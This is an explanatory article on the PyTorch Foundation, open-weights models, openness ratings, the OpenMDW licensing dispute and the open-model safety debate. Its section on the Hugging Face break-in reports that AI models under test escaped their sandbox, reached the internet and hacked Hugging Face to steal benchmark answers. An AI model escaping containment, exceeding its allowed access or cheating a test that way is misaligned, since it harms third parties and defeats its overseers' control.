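# The PyTorch Foundation in debates over open-source and open-weights AI

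## What the PyTorch Foundation governs, and how open-weights models depend on it

The PyTorch Foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects. It oversees PyTorch, the software that researchers and companies use to build many of today's AI models, and five related projects. Some of those models, such as Meta's Llama, are free for anyone to download, while others, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, stay on their developers' servers. The foundation doesn't own or set rules for either kind, and its work mostly concerns code, trademarks and conferences. It figures in debates about how open AI models should be because it supplies tools for both.

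### Weights, frameworks and inference engines

A large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. To produce the next word of an answer, a computer turns the text so far into numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through dozens of layers. Training sets the weights. The computer predicts the next word in a passage of real text, measures the error, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it, and adjusts them all slightly. After trillions of words, the weights hold what the model has learned. Engineers give a model's size in parameters, which here means the same thing as weights.

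An open-weights model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, even if the developer hasn't published the training data and code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model.

A file of weights needs other software to run it. A deep learning framework, such as PyTorch, is the software in which engineers write, train and run neural networks. The engineer describes the layers in ordinary Python. PyTorch then carries out the multiplications on the chips and records each operation so that it can trace an error back to every weight that contributed to it. An inference engine is more specialized software that runs a finished model efficiently for many users at once. vLLM, one of the most widely used inference engines, is built on PyTorch.

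### From one project to six

Meta released PyTorch in 2016 and led it for six years. On September 12, 2022, the Linux Foundation (2022) announced that the project was moving to a new PyTorch Foundation, with AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia as founding members and Ibrahim Haddad as its first executive director. In *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research*, Meta promised to keep PyTorch as its main framework and named a clear separation between business and technical governance as one of the new foundation's priorities.

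For two and a half years the foundation hosted only PyTorch. In May 2025 it became an umbrella organization and took in DeepSpeed, a library for spreading the training of very large models over many chips, and vLLM (PyTorch Foundation, 2025). Ray, which schedules AI work across clusters of machines, came next. In April 2026 Meta contributed Helion, a tool for writing kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on a chip (Linux Foundation, *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Helion as a Foundation-Hosted Project*, 2026). Safetensors, a file format for storing and sharing weights, joined the same week.

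When the PyTorch Foundation expanded, it explained that the maintainers of a hosted project keep running it but transfer its assets to the Linux Foundation and adopt open governance rules. For example, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now holds the Safetensors trademark and code repository, while two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work. The PyTorch Foundation also recognizes more than 100 other "ecosystem" projects that remain fully independent, including SGLang, an inference engine that competes with vLLM.

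### Who decides what

Legally, the PyTorch Foundation is a fund inside the Linux Foundation, which holds the money and has final authority over its use. Under the charter in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, amended in January 2026, a governing board approves the budget, elects officers, adopts policies and helps protect trademarks. The Linux Foundation or its affiliate LF Projects owns the trademarks.

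Companies can buy seats on this board. Platinum membership costs $350,000 a year, with a two-year commitment, and comes with one seat on the board and another on the Technical Advisory Council. When the Amsterdam cloud company Nebius joined at this level in October 2026, the PyTorch Foundation (2026) announced that one Nebius executive would fill both seats. Gold members pay $150,000 and get one board representative for every three members. Silver members, who pay between $5,000 and $75,000 depending on headcount, get one for every ten, up to three. Each representative has one vote.

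The advisory council coordinates work among the projects but does not direct anyone's code. It recommends where the board should spend money and votes on which projects get a seat on the council. The PyTorch Foundation lists council members from companies, including AMD, Arm, Nvidia and Huawei, and from projects, including DeepSpeed and Safetensors.

Maintainers make PyTorch's technical decisions. Each part of PyTorch has its own small group of maintainers. The core maintainers can veto these groups' decisions, and a lead core maintainer settles what the core maintainers cannot. PyTorch's published governance rules assign these positions to individuals, not their employers, so that no company can "buy their way into" technical decisions. The foundation's charter also bars its board from technical management of any project, including the rules for contributors and the license on the code.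 PyTorch's *Lead Core Maintainer Change* reports that the core maintainers voted in Alban Desmaison when Soumith Chintala stepped down as lead.

The board does have some hold over technical decisions, though a weak one. Four-fifths of the board can remove or replace PyTorch's lead maintainer, a power that the project's own rules give to three-quarters of the core maintainers, but this would take near-unanimity among competing companies. Employment probably matters more. The rules keep a company from owning a core maintainer's seat, but not from employing most of the people who hold one. When Desmaison first became a core maintainer, five of the group's seven members worked at Meta, according to the affiliations PyTorch gave at the time.

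LF AI & Data is a Linux Foundation body, separate from the PyTorch Foundation, whose Generative AI Commons designed the Model Openness Framework, a system for rating how open a model is. The two organizations have people in common. Matt White, the framework's lead author, ran the PyTorch Foundation for nearly two years before becoming its chief technology officer in February 2026. He also became the Linux Foundation's global CTO of AI, according to his post for the PyTorch Foundation (2026). Mark Collier, who succeeded White as executive director, holds the same title at LF AI & Data, according to the PyTorch Foundation. On its staff page, the foundation also credits Collier with a central role in shaping the definition of open-source AI at the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that approves open-source licenses. One person may therefore speak for several of these organizations, but a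 position of LF AI & Data is not a position of the PyTorch Foundation.

### One Llama release, from training to serving

Take Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta released in July 2024.

Meta made every decision about the model's training, including the data, the design, the size of the cluster and when to stop. The foundation provided PyTorch, which Meta could use without anyone's permission. Nvidia supplied the chips, and neither Meta nor the foundation controls that supply. Software matters at this stage because training takes far more memory than running a model. A common method stores 16 bytes for each weight: the weight itself, its gradient (the correction to apply), a more precise copy and two running averages. For 70 billion weights, that comes to 1,120 GB, enough to fill fourteen 80 GB chips before any text is processed. PyTorch and DeepSpeed both have tools for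 splitting this data across chips.

Meta alone decided whether to release the weights and under what license, which it wrote itself. The model's page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, offered the weights as Safetensors files. Safetensors was still a Hugging Face project in 2024, but the foundation now hosts it. Once someone has downloaded the files, neither Meta nor the foundation controls that copy.

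Many users fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a hospital's notes or a company's support tickets. In 2024 they could do this with TorchTune, a PyTorch project library that PyTorch (2026) lists as retired. Meta recommends TorchTitan, also from the PyTorch project, for its newest open-weights model. Nobody at Meta or the foundation sees the data a user fine-tunes on or has a say in how the resulting model behaves.

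The last step is serving the model to users, and here the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Developers usually release weights at 2 bytes each:

70 billion weights × 2 bytes = 140 billion bytes = 140 GB

Nvidia's H100, the standard data-center chip when Llama 3.1 came out, has 80 GB of memory. The model does not fit on one, so an inference engine such as vLLM has to split it across several. vLLM can cut each layer into slices, have each chip multiply its own slice, and then combine the partial results. It can also put different layers on different chips.

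Two chips hold 160 GB, which leaves 20 GB after the model's weights are loaded. While answering, the model also has to store data for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the conversation so far. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and each stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers per token, at 2 bytes a number. This comes to about 328,000 bytes per token, so 20 GB holds about 61,000 tokens, shared among all users. A single conversation at the model's maximum length of 128,000 tokens would need 42 GB. vLLM's best-known technique, PagedAttention, deals with this shortage by allocating memory in small blocks as each conversation grows, rather than reserving the maximum for every user in advance, as a simpler system would.

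Newer models are much harder to split across chips. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 2 bytes each, they take up 5,600 GB, which fills seventy 80 GB chips. Nine servers of eight chips could hold them, with almost no memory left for conversations. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would reduce this to 1,400 GB, or eighteen chips. Few people who had the weights could run such a model without software that someone else had already written and tuned.

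The foundation's hosting of some of this software matters less for serving models than one might think. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven engines and libraries that can run Meta's latest open-weights release, and vLLM is only one of them. The model has 816 billion parameters, and Meta promotes it as able to run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each, using Apple's MLX framework. At 2 bytes per weight the model would need 1,632 GB, so the desktop version must use about 1.25 bytes or less per weight. PyTorch also has rivals as a framework. Google, a founding member of the foundation, said in 2022 that it would keep investing in its own JAX and TensorFlow.

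A shared engine lets people outside the big laboratories run models faster. In *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026), vLLM's maintainers report that they raised the engine's throughput on one test of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open-weights model, 5.3-fold within three weeks of the model's release. On one large Nvidia system, vLLM generated text at a rate within 6 percent of DeepSeek's in-house engine. These are the project's own figures. If they hold up in ordinary use, anyone with the weights and enough hardware can now serve the model almost as efficiently as DeepSeek.

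### What the foundation cannot do

Closed models rely on the same tools. Joe Spisak, Meta's product director for PyTorch, said in the foundation's 2025 announcement that PyTorch underpins both Llama and ChatGPT. The foundation's work therefore does not favor open models as such, though most users of open weights, unlike closed developers, cannot afford to write their own software.

The charter gives the board no power over models, and the powers it does have would do little to restrict a model it considered dangerous. PyTorch's code carries the three-clause BSD license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code for any purpose, provided they keep the copyright notice and do not use the contributors' names as an endorsement. The board may not change that license, and a new one would not alter the terms for copies already in circulation. Control of the trademark could stop someone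 from selling a product under the name PyTorch, but not from running a model.

The maintainers have slightly more leverage than the board, since the vLLM team could decline to add support for a particular model. But anyone could then copy the code and add the support themselves, so a refusal would do little more than delay users. Meta can at least go to court over a breach of its license, but neither Meta nor the foundation can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

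### Which weights companies release now

Llama made Meta the best-known publisher of open weights, but its newer models are called Muse, and it has become harder to predict whether Meta will release their weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the first Muse model in April 2026, which Meta kept closed. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reported that in August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a home computer, under the standard Apache 2.0 license. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it had not decided whether to publish the weights, but it still planned to publish those of version 1.2, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

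*Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) describes Meta's October 12 launch of Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta called them its most capable models yet for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Three days later, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open under its own license and called it the most capable American open-weights model to date. Both descriptions can be right only if Muse Wonder's weights are closed, so Meta still publishes the weights of strong models but withholds those of its most capable ones.

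Meta's boast about Muse Spark Open covers only American models, and the open-weights families that now matter most are Chinese: Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi. PyTorch Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* ranks Qwen among the most influential and widely adopted series, though Alibaba Cloud had just become a Platinum member, which makes the praise somewhat less reliable. Better evidence comes from the December progress report that Simpson compiled, in which vLLM's engineers describe months of work to make DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 run well on both Nvidia and AMD chips.

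## How open a model is: the Model Openness Framework and the OpenMDW license

Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open both have open weights but different licenses. Other developers also publish their training code, and a few publish the training data. People call all of these models "open", and often "open source". White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Model Openness Framework* that "open" covers two separate things. They use "completeness" for how much of a model its developer has released and "openness" for how freely the licenses let other people use it. Their framework, the MOF, rates models on both.

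### Seventeen components and three classes

*The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (LF AI & Data, 2024) divides a full release into 17 components. *The MOF in a Nutshell*, also from LF AI & Data, lists 16, probably because it counts weights once, while the specification counts the final weights separately from those saved partway through training.

Class III (Open Model) requires a developer to release enough for others to run the model, fine-tune it and build products on it. Class II (Open Tooling Model) adds the code and test data that outsiders need to understand the training and check the developer's benchmark scores. Class I (Open Science Model) adds the training data and anything else needed to build a similar model. The table lists the components by type and shows what Meta released for Llama 3.1 70B.

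| Type | Component | Required from | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Model architecture | Class III | Released |
| Code | Inference code | Class II | Released |
| Code | Training, validation and testing code | Class II | Withheld |
| Code | Evaluation code | Class II | Partly released |
| Code | Supporting libraries and tools | Class II | Partly released |
| Code | Data preprocessing code | Class I | Withheld |
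| Data | Final weights and optimizer state | Class III | Weights only |
| Data | Sample outputs | Class III, optional | Some released |
| Data | Evaluation data | Class II | Partly released |
| Data | Training datasets | Class I | Withheld |
| Data | Intermediate weights | Class I | Withheld |
| Data | Metadata | Class I, optional | Some released |
| Documentation | Technical report | Class III | Released |
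| Documentation | Evaluation results | Class III | Released |
| Documentation | Model card | Class III | Released |
| Documentation | Data card | Class III | A few lines in the model card |
| Documentation | Research paper | Class I | Released |

Each component's license matters as much as its release. Code needs an OSI-approved license. Almost everything else needs a license that lets anyone use, study, change and share the material for any purpose. The exception is training data, which Class I allows under any terms or with no license, presumably because developers rarely own all of it.

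On completeness alone, Llama 3.1 70B comes close to Class III. One gap is the optimizer state, the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight. Under the common method described earlier, these would take up 560 GB, four times as much as the weights. The data card is also thin, because Meta's model card gives little information about the training data beyond its size, about 15 trillion tokens, and the fact that it came from publicly available sources.

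The license alone keeps Llama 3.1 70B out of every class. Under the Llama 3.1 Community License, a company whose products had "greater than 700 million monthly active users" when the model came out must ask Meta for permission, which Meta may give or refuse "in its sole discretion". Everyone else must follow an acceptable use policy that forbids military uses, among others. Anyone who trains a new model on Llama's outputs and distributes it must start its name with "Llama". Because these terms restrict who may use the model and for what, it would earn no class even if Meta published all of its training data.

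White and colleagues apply the same test to two older models. They count GPT-J as open because the research group EleutherAI released it under Apache 2.0. BLOOM, which came from an international collaboration of researchers called BigScience, is not open in the MOF's sense because its OpenRAIL license forbids a list of harmful uses. White and colleagues call it "source-available", meaning that people can obtain and inspect it but can't use it however they like. BLOOM is nonetheless unusually complete, since BigScience released more than most companies do, including checkpoints from the middle of training. An earlier scale, which graded models by how much access the public had, counted both models as open.

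BLOOM loses its rating because of those restrictions, which BigScience added to discourage harm. LF AI & Data explicitly leaves safety out of the MOF's scope, along with bias, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), security and privacy. Developers must publish evaluation results but may choose the tests, so a model that nobody has tested for dangerous abilities could still reach Class I. The rating would mean that outsiders have what they need to investigate the model, but not that anyone has done so or been satisfied with the results.

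Developers also largely rate themselves. In the Model Openness Tool, a website that applies the framework, a user enters each component and its license, and the software works out the class. The developer then includes a file with these details in the release. The specification doesn't assign anyone to check the entries. Outsiders can compare them with the published files, but until someone does, a class in the tool is a developer's declaration.

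### Grades, a threshold or just the weights

The OSI's Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, is a pass-or-fail standard, whereas the MOF grades models by class. To pass, a developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. All of this must be available on terms that let people use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must describe the training data in detail but need not release data that it can't legally share. This puts the OSI's threshold somewhere between the MOF's Class II and Class I.

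The best argument for the threshold is that weights alone aren't enough to study a model properly. Suppose a hospital finds that Llama 3.1 70B gives bad advice about drug doses. It can fine-tune the model until the advice improves, but it can't trace the advice to particular training documents or find out what else the model learned from them, because Meta hasn't said which documents it used. The label also has legal value because the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of the paperwork it requires for others, which gives companies that want the exemption a reason to use the term too loosely.

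Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's chief executive, takes a more pragmatic view and welcomes open weights even when a developer releases little else. There is a good case for this, because very few people could afford to retrain a large model even if they had the data, whereas many can run one on their own machines, fine-tune it, and keep using it after its developer stops supporting it. A developer who fears copyright suits over its training data may also be willing to publish only the weights, which would leave users better off than a closed model would.

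Hardly any developers of well-known models currently meet the OSI's standard. In May 2026 the industry analyst Stephen O'Grady surveyed 40 models that were not closed and found that none qualified as open-source AI. But when the OSI tested its definition in 2024, five models passed, including EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. The OSI also thought that BLOOM would probably pass with a different license. The survey suggests that a yes-or-no test gives users little information about the models most of them are choosing between, since all of those models fail. The G7 also sorted models into types in June 2026.

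The OSI and Zemlin disagree less than this suggests. *Linux's 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier*, the Open Source Initiative's September 2026 newsletter, promoted an article titled "Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better." and reported the OSI's support for calls on the United States to develop more open models. They disagree about how much the missing parts of a model matter, which depends on the user. A company that wants to fine-tune a model can do without the training data, but a researcher tracing a bias to its source needs it. Grades suit people choosing a model because they show which parts are missing. A law that grants an exemption requires a threshold, so the OSI's definition is more useful for that purpose.

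### One license for the whole release

A developer who followed the MOF's advice might need Apache 2.0 for the code, an open-data license for the weights and a Creative Commons license for the paper. Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, the Linux Foundation's submission to the OSI, recalls that academic researchers who tried this struggled to work out which license went where. Putting everything under Apache 2.0 would be simpler, but the Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) points out that it may be unclear whether a software license covers weights, or what it means for a model's outputs. Many models have no license at all; White and colleagues cite a study that put the share on Hugging Face at about 65 percent.

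The Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW to solve this, with contributions from Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and the PyTorch Foundation. It lets anyone "deal in the Model Materials without restriction", under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. The "Model Materials" are the model and any related code, data and documents the developer releases under the license. People who pass them on must include the license and the existing copyright notices, but they don't have to share their own changes. The license puts no conditions on the model's outputs. The materials come with no warranty, and users are responsible for clearing any rights other people hold in them, such as the copyright of an author whose book was in the training data.

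OpenMDW lets developers choose what to release. Caldeira (2025) explains in *Simplifying AI Model Licensing with OpenMDW* that, in the MOF's terms, the license addresses openness but not completeness. A company can release a single file of weights under OpenMDW and publish nothing else. That would broadly fit Zemlin's view, but the model would not qualify for Class III or meet the OSI's definition.

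The PyTorch Foundation launched OpenMDW jointly with the Linux Foundation in 2025 and has promoted it since. PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* presents the license as the future standard for open models, as Apache 2.0 and MIT are for software. However, the Linux Foundation is the license's steward and alone represents it before the OSI.

Version 1.1 came out on May 28, 2026, with one substantive change. Under version 1.0, users lost their rights if they sued someone on the grounds that the Model Materials infringed a patent. Version 1.1 extends this to copyright suits, with an exception for users responding to a similar suit against them. Corporate lawyers had asked for the change, and Dolan later explained that Nvidia's own model license inspired it. On the day of the release, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Nvidia would use version 1.1 for future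 models in four of its model families, including its Nemotron language models.

Nvidia now accounts for most of the license's use. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), published on the OpenMDW website, counted 48 groups of releases from 12 publishers at the end of August, 30 of them from Nvidia. Counting was difficult because a model's page sometimes named one license while its files contained another. Arcee AI moved its Trinity models to OpenMDW, Poolside uses it for its coding models, and ByteDance and IBM have used the earlier version. Meta helped write OpenMDW but used other licenses for Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open.

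### The dispute at the Open Source Initiative

The Linux Foundation submitted version 1.1 of OpenMDW to the OSI for approval on August 13, 2026. The 2024 specification of the MOF, the Linux Foundation's own rating system, requires an OSI-approved license for code. Under that specification, a model released entirely under OpenMDW can't strictly reach Class III until the OSI approves the license. Even with approval, a model under OpenMDW wouldn't necessarily be open-source AI, because the OSI's definition also requires the training code and information about the data.

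Within an hour of the submission, Richard Fontana of Red Hat objected to the new copyright clause. Fontana (2026), in *For Approval*, gave the example of a programmer who believes a model infringes the copyright in their code. If the programmer sues, they lose their rights to the model and to any Python code that came with it. Fontana knew of no approved license that worked this way. Fontana thought the timing made the clause worse, because many open-source programmers already feel that AI companies have misappropriated their work for training.

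Dolan defended the clause by arguing that people should not be able to rely on a license to a model while telling a court that the model is unlawful. Open-source licenses have long applied this principle to patents, because patents were the main legal threat to software. The main legal threat to AI models is copyright, because developers build them from huge collections of other people's work. Dolan added that a user can sue over a model's outputs and keep the license, as long as the suit doesn't allege that the model itself infringes. The Llama licenses, by contrast, also end when a user sues over outputs.

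The precedents only partly support Dolan's position. Several approved licenses revoke a user's copyright permissions if the user brings a patent suit, and Fontana admitted misreading one of them. There are far fewer precedents for revoking those permissions over a copyright suit. Dolan cited the OCLC Research Public License 2.0, which ends when a user sues a contributor for "intellectual property infringement", but acknowledged not being familiar with it.

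The lawyer Pamela Chestek argued that the comparison between patents and copyright doesn't work, because a company can infringe a patent without knowing it exists but can infringe a copyright only by copying. Earlier in the thread, Chestek (2026) had raised the case of a developer who includes someone else's MIT-licensed package in an OpenMDW release and ignores the MIT license. If the package's author sues, the author loses the right to use the model, despite having done nothing wrong. Chestek considered this a form of immunity for the copier and opposed version 1.1 because of it.

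Dolan replied that there is no immunity, because the author can still sue, win damages and perhaps stop the model's distribution altogether, and gives up only the license to the model. Dolan doubted that such an author would even want to keep using it. Dolan gave the example of SCO, which sued over the Linux kernel while continuing to distribute it.

Dolan is right about what the clause does, but it could harm an honest author more than Dolan acknowledges. A small company might build its main product on Nemotron and then find its own code, copied without credit, in the release. It would have to stop using the model in order to sue, so it might well decide not to. SCO is a good example of a company that deserves to lose a license, but the clause would treat the small company the same way. Dolan rejected an exception for suits brought in good faith because every plaintiff would claim it. That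 objection is reasonable, but it leaves the small company's problem unsolved.

Other complaints concerned the drafting. The license covers "one or more" models and doesn't define a release, so Fontana worried that a suit over one model could end a user's rights to documents about a different one. Fontana suggested that developers list everything a release contains. Dolan replied for the Linux Foundation that each release is a separate agreement. Dolan welcomed the suggestion and said the foundation could probably publish guidance encouraging such lists, but saw no need to change the license.

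Chestek also feared that a court could read the paragraph on clearing other people's rights as imposing a duty that a user might breach. Dolan read it as a disclaimer. Sado (2026), another participant, found Dolan's reading more natural but still had concerns. Dolan called the criticism of the wording "probably fair" and offered to clarify it in the license's FAQ. Both versions of the license contain the paragraph. Chestek was open to approving version 1.0 if the Linux Foundation fixed it.

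By late August the participants were also arguing about which standard to apply. McCoy Smith wrote that the OSI judges AI licenses against both its general Open Source Definition and its AI definition. Fontana pointed out that the OSI's rules also require a license to provide "software freedom", and let it reject a license that doesn't, even if the license meets every specific criterion. Luis Villa complained that nobody had ever defined the term. Chestek valued the requirement as a check on licenses that technically satisfy the definition but give one company an advantage. Dolan had already argued that the Open Source Definition contains no rule about when a license may end, and that anyone who wants one should propose an amendment rather than apply such a rule to a pending submission. Fontana also opposed judging OpenMDW by a looser standard for AI licenses, since people could use it for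 ordinary software.

The Open Source Initiative's *August 2026 Archives by thread* (2026) lists 102 messages over 19 days, most of them about OpenMDW. In the September newsletter, OSI executive director Duane O'Brien wrote that the OSI had encouraged the Linux Foundation to submit the license and expected the process to be "messy". The newsletter reported no decision.

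## Whether open weights and open tools make AI safer

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and said it rivaled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Some officials also reportedly wanted to bar American companies from using Chinese open-weights models.

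On July 24, technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It had more than 270 signatories by August 3. All six founding members of the PyTorch Foundation signed, directly or through a parent company, and so did the Linux Foundation, the PyTorch Foundation's parent. The PyTorch Foundation did not sign in its own name, so the letter isn't its own position, though its absence doesn't imply disagreement, given that its parent signed.

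Many of those involved had money at stake. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) pointed out that wider use of open weights could sell more of Nvidia's chips. Google and OpenAI signed the call a few days late. Anthropic did not sign, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) noted that Anthropic has never released an open-weights model.

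### The Linux Foundation's case and Amodei's reply

On July 27, the Linux Foundation argued in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that open-source software became trustworthy because anyone could inspect it, find flaws and fix them. It said that attackers now use advanced AI, so defenders need models that are just as capable. It also warned that if a handful of companies hold all the best models, a breach or failure at one of them could do widespread damage, and outsiders might not notice it.

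The Linux Foundation applied this argument to tools as well as models. It argued that outsiders should also be able to test an AI agent's "harness", the software that lets a model observe its surroundings and take actions, because the agent's behavior depends heavily on it. The post mentions PyTorch as a tool for training both open and closed models, mainly to credit Nvidia's contributions. The Linux Foundation asked policymakers to recognize open models and open tooling as "defensive assets", but conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that openness doesn't remove the need for rigorous testing.

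Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter the same day in a company post. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little about misuse, because few attackers are legitimate American businesses. His main concern was authoritarian governments' own models, which chip controls are meant to address. To address misuse, he proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

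Amodei worried more about open weights because developers can't withdraw them or easily monitor or restrict their use, and because attackers may gain more than defenders. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. Amodei thought this was at least as likely as the letter's more hopeful view, but he didn't claim to know it would happen and said the question should be settled by testing.

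Both sides favor testing and neither wants a ban, but they differ over what should happen before anyone has been harmed. The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants developers to look for dangerous capabilities before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is more defensible with a closed model because its developer can withdraw it, whereas thousands of people may already have copies of an open-weights model by the time the harm becomes clear.

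### Where the comparison with software fails

The Linux Foundation's argument works well for PyTorch itself. In 2025 its maintainers disclosed a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) that let a malicious model file run code on a user's computer, even in a loading mode meant to prevent this. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw, and users had strong reason to upgrade because the risk of not doing so fell mostly on them.

The person running a model may want its dangerous capabilities. Someone who plans to attack a hospital's network, for example, has no reason to replace the weights with a safer version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model that people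 were downloading more than three million times a month.

Weights are also much harder to inspect and correct than code, because nobody can read through billions of numbers and delete the ones that help with cyberattacks the way a programmer can find and rewrite a faulty line. Publishing weights still helps safety researchers, some of whose work requires access to a model's internals. Metasploit, an open-source hacking toolkit that both security teams and criminals use, would be a closer comparison than PyTorch. Many security professionals think such tools are worth having because defenders benefit more than attackers, not because the danger can be removed by editing the code.

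Safetensors shows what good governance of tools can achieve. Many older weight files used pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data, so opening a stranger's model could run hidden code. As Hugging Face explains, a Safetensors file contains only a header of up to 100 MB, which describes the data, and the numbers themselves. Loading the file doesn't run any code from it. When the project joined in April, the PyTorch Foundation (2026) presented it as a way to share models more securely. Hugging Face is now working with the PyTorch team on using the format within PyTorch.

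The Safetensors format protects users from malicious files, but it doesn't stop them from using a model to harm others. A model that can write working cyberattacks can still do so when loaded from a Safetensors file. The Linux Foundation applies the phrase "defensive assets" to both models and tools, but the case for tools is much stronger. Amodei's testing proposal wouldn't affect PyTorch or Safetensors.

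### How European law separates tools from models

The EU's AI Act already treats open tools and open-weights models differently. Normally, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical help it needs to comply. Article 25 exempts anyone who publishes tools or components under a free and open-source license, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A firm that builds a hiring system with PyTorch must therefore meet its own obligations without requiring such an agreement from PyTorch's maintainers.

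Open-source general-purpose models get a narrower exemption. Their developers can skip some technical documentation if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. For Llama 3.1 70B, this gives:

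6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

That falls below the threshold, but a model twice the size with the same training data would exceed it. Developers of models above the threshold must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The EU therefore already requires something close to what Amodei proposes.

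The Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, covers software security. It puts the heaviest duties on companies that sell products, and lighter ones on "open-source software stewards", organizations that provide lasting support for free software meant for commercial use. The Linux Foundation probably counts as PyTorch's steward, since the PyTorch Foundation is a fund inside it. A steward must have a security policy that covers how developers handle vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with regulators. If it is involved in development, it must also report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, though regulators can't fine stewards for breaking any of the Act's rules.

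### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, an incident that both sides of the dispute can cite. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two ways of running code in the company's data-processing software. Safetensors removes this kind of risk for weights, but datasets had their own loading software. The agent then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

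Hugging Face first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials and attack data stayed in-house. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready, but added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* pointed out that Hugging Face has a business interest in this advice because it hosts open models.

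On July 21, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its closed models had carried out the attack. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a set of hacking problems, with some of the models' usual safeguards turned off. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape the test environment and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

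This supports the Linux Foundation's claim that closed models are not safe simply because their weights are private. But the Linux Foundation overstated the role of open models when it wrote that the defenders could fix the problem "only because of their access to open models". Hugging Face described GLM-5.2 as a way to work much faster. OpenAI also later admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives vetted defenders access to its models' cyber capabilities. Earlier admission might have prevented the blocked requests, although Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive data to another company.

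Amodei's side can point out that OpenAI afterward deactivated the unreleased model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. That would have been impossible if the model had been on Hugging Face for anyone to download. The attack also happened with safeguards reduced, and anyone who runs an open-weights model can reduce its safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks. This probably made the model more useful to Hugging Face, but it would help an attacker too.

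### How capable the open models are

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It estimated that the best open-weights models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on several simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. Safeguards barely hindered the tests.

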